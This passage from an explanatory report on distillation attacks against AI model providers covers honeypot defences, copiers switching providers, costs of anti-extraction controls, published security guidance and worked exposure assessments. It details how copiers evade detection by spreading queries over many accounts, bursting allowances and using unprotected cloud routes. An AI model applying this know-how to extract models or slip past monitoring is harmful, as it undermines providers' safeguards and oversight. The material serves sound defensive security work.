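For medicine and finance, the researchers built honeypots of 1,500 facts each. The medical one included obsolete ideas such as humoral pathology, the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. A language model proposed candidates, and the researchers discarded any that overlapped heavily with the test questions or raised a trial student's score by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each remaining fact led to at least three others, and none led back to useful material.

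Each incoming query gets a suspicion score, s:

s = 0.20 + 0.15 × long + 0.15 × f + min(0.35, 0.7 × u)

Here "long" is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens and 0 otherwise, f reflects words such as "explain" and "which", and u is the share of the copier's budget already spent. When s passes 0.6, the API adds a sentence about a honeypot fact to its answer. A copier whose software chooses new questions from earlier answers may then ask about that fact, and each reply leads to more honeypot facts.

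A long query with f at 1 passes the threshold once u exceeds one seventh, or after about 143 queries from a budget of 1,000. A real provider would have to guess the copier's budget. A nurse who asks long medical questions all afternoon could also pass the threshold. Dai and Dong report no loss of accuracy for legitimate users, but they represented those users with questions from standard tests, which aren't much like the questions a nurse would ask over a working day.

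The study also gives a formula for the least share of the remaining queries that the honeypot should absorb:

1 − (1 − k / (F + k))^n

F is the number of questions the copier is already considering, k is the number each hint adds, and n is the number of queries left. With F = 297, k = 3 and n = 500, the result is 99 percent. But the expression gives the chance that at least one of 500 queries lands in the honeypot when each has a 1 percent chance, so it probably overstates the share. The experiments are a better guide.

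In the experiments, agreement fell by an average of 6.2 percent, as mentioned earlier. The effect is weaker against copiers who don't base their questions on earlier answers, and it starts later against those who split their queries between sessions. A provider could use a honeypot alongside other defences, but a fall of that size is unlikely to stop a well-funded rival.

The benchmark and the honeypot study are both independent of the AI companies, but they share a co-author, Yushun Dong of Florida State University, so they aren't fully independent of each other.

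### Whether copiers went elsewhere

A provider can stop extraction on its own service without reducing the total across all providers. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that copiers move to the least protected provider. In October, a press report citing unnamed sources said they had. Outsiders can't tell how many copiers moved or whether Anthropic's controls were the reason, because they don't know who the sources were or what traffic they had seen.

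The argument is plausible because changing targets is easy. Anthropic saw MiniMax switch much of its traffic to a new model within a day, and the joint US advisory describes systems that change routes automatically.

Displacement to other providers could offset most of the fall that one provider measures. Suppose a copier collects 100 million reasoning tokens a day from one provider, and new controls reduce this to 5 million. If the copier then collects 80 million a day from a competitor, its total falls by only 15 percent, although the first provider could accurately report a 95 percent fall. KultureGeek raises the same objection to Anthropic's figure, which covers only Anthropic's own platform.

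Copiers can also switch to another product from the same company. Anthropic's classifier covers its stronger models but not necessarily the less advanced ones. When OpenAI described the July campaign, it had not yet given partner-hosted models the same protections as its own tools. Tom's Hardware also reports that tool outputs still needed more checks.

Displacing copiers can still help the provider. A copier who switches to a weaker model has a worse teacher model, and one who goes through a reseller may pay more or get less reliable answers. A provider whose most capable model has a dangerous skill may be satisfied if copiers turn to models that lack it.

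Companies could check for displacement by comparing their extraction counts over the same months. If extraction fell at Anthropic in September but rose at a competitor, and the same payment cards appeared at both, that would be strong evidence of displacement. OpenAI's public figures aren't enough for this comparison. The company says its enforcement accelerated markedly over the summer, but that was mostly before Anthropic restricted new accounts on 31 August.

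### Sharing information

Such comparisons require companies to share evidence. OpenAI shared what it learned from the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI also gives other model providers "indicators of compromise", technical details that can help them recognise the same activity. Anthropic shares indicators with AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities, according to SecurityBrief Asia, a technology news site.

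The Forum is a natural place for developers to share these warnings. If one company's warning lets three others act a week earlier, the copier has one less week to copy from each of them. But a developers' forum has less influence over resellers and small hosting companies, some of which profit from the traffic.

The US government also became more involved in 2026. In an April memorandum, the White House warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, according to a commentary by Sokhansanj first published by Lawfare, a law and security site. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on the subject the same month. In May, while President Trump was visiting China, Anthropic published a policy paper that presented distillation as a central problem in US-China competition.

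The joint advisory in September was more specific, naming companies and describing what providers should look for. This can help providers recognise an extraction campaign, but it can't make someone abroad who is copying a model delete the answers they have already collected.

### What the controls cost

The most obvious harm is to customers who are wrongly blocked. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the top of Anthropic's stated range, a service with 10 million honest requests a day would wrongly block about 10,000 of them. A coding agent that sends 50 requests in one task would have a nearly 5 percent chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, if errors fell at random.

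Anthropic bills for certain blocked requests even when it returns no answer, so some wrongly blocked customers now pay for the mistake. The charge for one request may be tiny, but a company whose software retries automatically could pay for the same error many times. A provider could avoid this and keep most of the deterrent by refunding customers who successfully appeal, or by waiving the charge for the first few blocks each month.

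The limits on moving and editing conversations affect customers who never try to see the hidden reasoning. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their integrations, the code that connects their products to Claude. Developers may have good reasons to alter earlier messages, such as shortening a long conversation or removing private information. They now have to find another way to do this or accept that the model will lose some of its earlier reasoning.

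Anthropic also gave up income, turning away trillions of paid tokens of traffic, according to KultureGeek. At a round price of $10 per million output tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million, though input tokens usually cost less. Because copiers are paying customers, turning them away makes the company's concern about copying more credible. This would be harder for a smaller provider, which might depend on a few large customers and hesitate to investigate them.

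Other defences make the answers worse. Dai and Dong argue that most defences that act during extraction reduce quality for honest customers, so their own system only adds a sentence to the answer. Even that can reduce trust. A doctor whose session triggered the detector might find a remark about humoral pathology at the end of an answer and wonder what else the model had got wrong.

Outside researchers face new obstacles as well. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because fraudulent customers often used these routes. Students and independent researchers are the most likely to lack the documents a company can provide. Yet outsiders found the July reasoning leaks, and a provider that makes such work too difficult may not learn about the next weakness until someone has used it to copy a model.

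Linking accounts also raises a privacy concern. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* repeats an X user's observation that a company able to trace fraudulent accounts to particular labs can probably identify its other users too. Providers need some of this ability to find extraction campaigns, but customers have reason to ask who can use it and for what.

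### The case against the alarm

Critics can accept that copying happens and still argue that providers exaggerate its importance and ask everyone else to put up with the measures against it. Sokhansanj wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict access to AI models. If a rival could have built a similar model from its own research, open-weight models and purchased data, tighter controls would burden honest customers and barely delay the rival.

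CNAS (2026) describes adversarial distillation as one of three ways for Chinese developers to catch up, alongside industrial espionage and efforts to get more computing power. Curbing one might lead developers to put more effort into the others. The largest figures in the debate count exchanges or tokens, which don't measure how much the student model improved.

Others doubt that the controls can succeed at all. Uren (2026) concluded this in July in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, after Anthropic had accused Alibaba of its largest known distillation attack. The later 90 to 99 percent fall is evidence against the strongest version of this view, at least for reasoning traces on one company's service. But Uren is concerned with the whole ecosystem, and the view could still hold if copiers moved elsewhere.

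Critics also accuse the developers of inconsistency. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The legal questions differ, since PC Gamer notes that a court had found Anthropic's training on copyrighted books to be fair use, while the settlement dealt with claims that it had pirated copies. Still, a company that trained its models on other people's work without asking is in a weak moral position when it objects to others training on those models' outputs.

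Anthropic replies that distillation can be legitimate and that it objects to illicit copying that strips away safeguards. Anthropic's past conduct towards authors doesn't make a copied model any safer. Its main example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. According to The Tribune, Anthropic says Zhipu built the model by extracting cyber capabilities from leading American models. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete exploits.

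The assessment shows that the model is dangerous but can't show how much of its skill came from extraction. Zhipu also had its own researchers, data and computing power. In Anthropic's other example, a question about surveillance cameras linked to China's People's Liberation Army reached Claude through Moonshot's Kimi service. This is evidence of unauthorised use, which a provider may have good reason to stop, but answering one question doesn't transfer a capability to another model.

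The new controls may help settle this disagreement. If distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, as the US agencies claim, their progress should slow once they lose most of their access to reasoning. If they keep improving at the same pace, the critics will have a stronger case. Any slowdown will take time to appear because the companies can keep using the answers they already have, and the comparison will be informative only if they haven't found another supplier.

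## How a provider assesses its exposure

To judge its own exposure, a provider needs to know what someone could copy from its model, how many answers that would take, how many answers one actor could collect before losing access, and how much damage a copy would do. It doesn't need to know how much distillation has helped its rivals in general.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Usual mistake |
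|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the asset and the copier's goal | Test scores against freely available models | Research and product staff | Writing "the model" instead of a capability |
| 2. Estimate Q, the useful answers required | Published experiments, the provider's own copying tests | Research staff | Borrowing a figure from a study with a different goal |
| 3. List outputs and access routes | API settings, partner and reseller contracts | Engineers, lawyers, partners | Listing only the provider's own API |
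| 4. Estimate N and r, the accounts and their daily queries | Groups of linked accounts from past cases, account limits | Security and billing staff | Treating the limit on one account as the limit on one actor |
| 5. Measure T, the detection delay | Dates of the first query and the last block | Security staff, partners | Starting the clock at the first alert |
| 6. Compare H = N × r × T with Q | A range for each estimate | The assessor | Multiplying three best guesses |
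| 7. Judge the harm of a copy | Sales at risk, dangerous skills, the cost of building the same thing honestly | Finance, product and safety staff | Assuming that every feasible copy is a disaster |
| 8. Choose controls and test again | Effect on honest customers, results of a repeat test | The head of the service | Assuming that a control works because someone switched it on |

The asset at risk is whatever the model does better than models anyone can download. Suppose a model scores 80 on a test of legal questions, where the best open-weight model scores 79, but leads by 25 points on a test of finding software flaws. A copier has little to gain from its legal answers. The assessor can then state the copier's goal in numbers, such as training a student model that closes half of the 25-point gap.

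Security teams often measure how quickly they respond to alerts, which is different from T. Suppose a copier sends its first query on 1 March, the software raises an alert on 9 March, staff close the first account on 12 March, and the last account loses access on 29 March. The team could report a response time of three days, but the copier had access for 28. Estimates of T from past cases also tend to be too short, because the provider can date only the campaigns it found.

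Giving each estimate as a range shows which one most needs better evidence. If N lies between 300 and 3,000, r between 200 and 1,000, and T between two hours and 28 days, H could be anywhere from 5,000 to 84 million. The highest value is 10 times the lowest for N, 5 times for r, and 336 times for T, so the provider should spend its next month measuring T.

MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, an entry in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the harm as the thief getting unlimited use of a service without paying its owner. This slightly overstates the gain, because the thief still has to pay for computers to run the copy. Commercially, a copy is worth no more to a rival than the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same capability. A provider needs to judge dangerous capabilities separately, because the harm from their misuse falls on other people and isn't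 limited by that cost.

### What the published guidance offers

Four public guides can help with parts of this work, but none sets a pass mark for extraction. *Extract AI Model*, an ATLAS entry by the American non-profit MITRE, covers copying a model through an API. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes security advice, released a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks written for NIST, the US standards institute. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) contains RAND's advice and includes an online tool that recommends controls based on the user's answers.

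| Guide | What an assessor can use | What the assessor still has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's ATLAS | A description of the attack, and advice to limit each user's queries | The limit that would keep H below Q |
| OWASP's list | Outputs, quotas and monitoring to check | Whether these measures together would stop a copy |
| NIST's taxonomy | Common terms for attacks and defences | Every quantity in the assessment |
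| RAND's guide | Controls for each stage of a system's life, in order of likely benefit | How far each control reduces this provider's exposure |

ATLAS is most useful for the early steps. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* notes that an attacker may have legitimate access, so the assessor should count paying customers among the possible copiers. According to insidejob's *Extract AI Model*, which republishes the ATLAS entry, the entry's "realized" label means that the technique has appeared in real attacks. The label doesn't show whether a provider's own limits are adequate. In a copy of ATLAS hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, the main advice is to limit "the total number and rate of queries a user can perform", but it gives no figure.

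OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the previous edition, names extraction as a risk and advises providers to restrict log-probabilities and logit bias. It also recommends quotas for each "single source entity". A provider could follow that advice exactly and still lose its model to someone who spreads queries across 1,000 accounts. Several of the entry's 15 measures, such as keeping part of the service running under heavy load, have little to do with copying, so the number of measures a provider has adopted is a poor guide to its exposure.

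This risk rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list. A summary by the security company Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), reports that OWASP no longer considers limits on the number of requests sufficient and wants spending caps and controls that count tokens. These help against someone collecting long answers. But Invicti attributes the change to how easily attackers can trigger expensive computation, which is a different problem from extraction, because someone copying a model may send cheap requests and pay for all of them.

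The higher rank doesn't show that extraction has become more common either. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes counted for 75 percent of the ranking and recorded incidents for 25 percent, and that the votes caused this rise. OWASP also warns against reading too much into low incident counts, because good defences keep attacks out of the records. A provider with no known extraction cases may also have poor monitoring.

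NIST's terms help different teams describe the same attack, but providers need to use the categories carefully. A summary on Podbean lists model extraction among NIST's privacy attacks, alongside training data reconstruction. A provider that hands the whole category to its privacy team may test for leaked personal details but never count queries. The terminology doesn't come with a test, which is unsurprising because Vassilev and colleagues intended it to inform other standards and future practice guides.

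RAND comes closest to telling a provider which controls to adopt first. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks controls by a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses, and presents the ranking as a starting point because organisations differ. RAND's *Operate* links model stealing to a specific control, restricting the model's interface to authorised users. This control is sound, but many copiers in the 2026 campaigns used accounts that the provider had authorised. RAND rates the consequence of extraction as "High" without distinguishing between models, so a provider still has to judge the harm for its own models.

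Anyone combining these guides should match risks by name, because the numbers differ. RAND's table uses LLM08 for excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power to act. In OWASP's 2026 list, excessive agency is LLM03, and LLM08 is the exposure of hidden context.

### Copying one's own model

A provider can measure some of its exposure by trying to copy its own model. There is little published advice on how to do this. idvorkin-ai-tools' *Unbounded Consumption*, a page on a personal site, suggests running a small set of scripted queries to see how cheaply someone could harvest answers, then confirming that a spending cap and an alert exist. *Query Restrictions*, by the security company Mindgard, advises setting query limits based on the results of a test report. A provider also needs to train a student model on the harvested answers to see how closely it can copy the original.

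A fuller test could go as follows:

1. The head of the service approves the test in writing, as does any cloud platform involved. The approval fixes the number of queries, the accounts and the date by which the testers must delete the student.
2. The testers choose one capability and a public student model. They record the student's score on test questions that they keep out of the training data.
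3. They open accounts with the same limits as a new customer's and collect answers until they reach the budget or lose access. The staff who watch the traffic don't know when the test will start.
4. They train separate students on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers and score each one.
5. They train a control student on the same questions, answered by an open-weight model.
6. They record the times of the first query, the first alert, the first human review and the last block.

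If the monitoring stops the testers early, they have a value for T but too few answers for the larger students. They can collect the remaining answers internally to finish measuring Q.

The control student matters because some of the improvement may come from training on relevant questions, regardless of where the answers come from. These invented scores show the difference.

| Student | Score on the test |
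|---|---|
| Before training | 41 |
| 100 answers from the provider's model | 42 |
| 1,000 answers from the provider's model | 47 |
| 10,000 answers from the provider's model | 55 |
| 10,000 answers from an open-weight model | 50 |

The largest set of answers raised the score by 14 points, but a copier could have gained nine of those without the provider's model, so the model added five. If the provider considers a five-point advantage harmful, Q for this capability is about 10,000 answers. At 5,000 tokens an answer and the round price of $10 per million tokens, those answers would cost a copier $500.

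A student model's failure to improve is weaker evidence. It shows only that these testers needed more than 10,000 answers with this student and these questions. A rival with a better student or better questions might need fewer. The provider should repeat the test when stronger open-weight models come out, even if its own model hasn't changed.

One test also gives only one value of T. If the monitoring catches five tests out of five, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The provider can vary the test by spreading the queries over more accounts or opening new accounts after the first ban to see whether staff recognise the same actor. It also has to run the detector on honest customers' traffic, since a system that blocks everyone would pass all these tests.

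OpenAI's tests of automated attacks on hidden reasoning measured only whether an attack recovered a reasoning trace, not how much a student model learned from it or how soon anyone noticed the attack.

### A large provider with a general model

A hypothetical company sells a general language model through its own API and one cloud platform. Its main asset is the model's reasoning across many subjects, which is far better than that of open-weight models. The likely copier is a rival developer with a capable student model. The company sets Q at 1 million useful answers, a little more than the 800,000 samples in DeepSeek's distillation set. The model returns text, tool calls and summaries of its reasoning.

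The largest group of linked accounts the company has found had 1,000 accounts. Each account may send 1,000 queries a day, so a group that size could send 1 million a day (Q). The company blocked the last account 28 days after the group's first query, by which time the group could have sent 28 million queries (H).

With so long a delay, no plausible correction to the other estimates would change the conclusion. The copier would still succeed if it had 36 accounts instead of 1,000, or if Q were 20 million. If only one answer in 20 were useful, it would still have 1.4 million useful answers. To prevent this, the company would have to stop the copier within a day.

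To assess the harm, the company then estimates that a rival would otherwise spend $30 million to reach the same level. A million answers with reasoning would cost about $50,000, so copying is well worth attempting. Halving every customer's allowance would leave H at 14 million and annoy honest customers, so the company instead installs software that links related accounts and suspends them automatically. In repeated tests, the last test account loses access within two hours, which reduces H to about 83,000, or 8 percent of Q.

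That looks safe, but the new verdict is much more fragile than the old one.

| Assumption | H | Q | H as a share of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28-day delay | 28,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,800% |
| Two-hour delay | 83,000 | 1,000,000 | 8% |
| Two hours, 5,000 accounts | 417,000 | 1,000,000 | 42% |
| Two hours, but the copier wants one narrow skill | 83,000 | 50,000 | 167% |
| Two hours, but each account uses its daily allowance at once | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
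| Two hours, but the copier returns with 11 more sets of accounts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Two hours on the API (900 accounts), 28 days on the cloud platform (100 accounts) | 2,875,000 | 1,000,000 | 288% |

Having five times as many accounts doesn't change the conclusion, but access through the cloud platform does. Only a tenth of the accounts use the platform, yet they collect 2.8 million answers because the company's software doesn't cover it. The company measured T on the API and had assumed T applied everywhere.

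The figure of 83,000 assumes that each account spreads its daily allowance of 1,000 queries evenly over the day. If an account can send all 1,000 in the first two hours, suspending it then achieves nothing. An hourly limit of 50 would cap the total at 100,000 and still let a customer send 1,000 queries over a day.

Replacement accounts are harder to deal with. If the copier needs six hours to prepare each new set, the twelfth set finishes less than four days after the first one started. The company can work out how many accounts a copier needs in total:

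accounts needed = Q / (r × T) = 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 1/12) = 12,000

At $20 each, 12,000 accounts would cost $240,000. Stricter identity checks that raised the price to $500 per account would increase the total to $6 million. A rival hoping to save $30 million might still pay that, but it would have to find 12,000 identities that pass the checks, and each ban would give the provider more evidence for recognising the next set of accounts.

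For broad reasoning, the verdict depends mainly on whether the copier can come back and whether the response is equally fast on every route. For the narrow skill, it depends on Q, because one set of accounts already collects more than enough answers. The company should record a separate verdict for each. It adds the hourly limit and the identity checks, asks the cloud platform to run the same software, and repeats the tests on both routes. For the narrow skill, it would need to cut the delay to about 70 minutes or make the answers less useful to a student model.

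### A small provider with a narrow classifier

Suppose a firm of six people grades storm damage to roofs. Insurers send a photograph and get back one of five grades. The firm trained its classifier on 20,000 labelled photographs. A competitor with similar photographs might need a quarter as many answers to copy the classifier, so Q is 5,000. One account making 1,000 queries a day could collect them in five days.

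Better monitoring wouldn't help much, because a competitor's queries would look just like those of an honest insurer, which might send 5,000 photographs in a week after a storm. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch the copying to 50 days, but it would make the service useless to insurers when they most need it. The firm has to accept that any customer could copy the classifier.

The firm may not need to worry about extraction. A competitor would pay $250 for 5,000 answers at five cents each, while hiring surveyors to grade the same photographs at $2 each would cost $10,000. Extraction therefore saves the competitor $9,750, and an expense that size is unlikely to have kept competitors out of the market. The firm can return grades without exact scores, forbid copying in its contract, and spend its money on better service instead of hiring someone to watch the traffic, which would cost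 more than the competitor saves.

A provider with the same numbers would have reason to decide differently if its product were a classifier that detects fraudulent payments. RAND warns that attackers can look for weaknesses in a stolen model before attacking the original. A criminal could try thousands of payments on a copy without alerting the bank. The provider should sell only to banks whose identity it has checked and set Q by how closely a copy must match the original's mistakes.

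### Checking someone else's assessment

A customer, insurer or regulator who receives a finished assessment can check it with these questions:

- Which capability did the assessor consider, and how far does the model lead the best open-weight model in it?
- Does Q come from a copying test, or from a study with a similar goal, student and supply of data?
- Which cloud platforms, resellers and subscriptions did the assessor include, and who supplied the figures for each?
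- Does N include the accounts that a copier could open after a ban?
- How many queries can an account send within the detection delay if it sends them as fast as the limits allow?
- Did the assessor measure T from the first query to the last block, and in how many cases or tests?
- How often does the monitoring flag honest customers, and how does the provider know?
- Does the verdict survive if Q is half the estimate or the copier returns ten times?
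- What would the copier pay to get the same capability another way?
- Who ran the tests, and has the provider changed its model, limits or partners since then?
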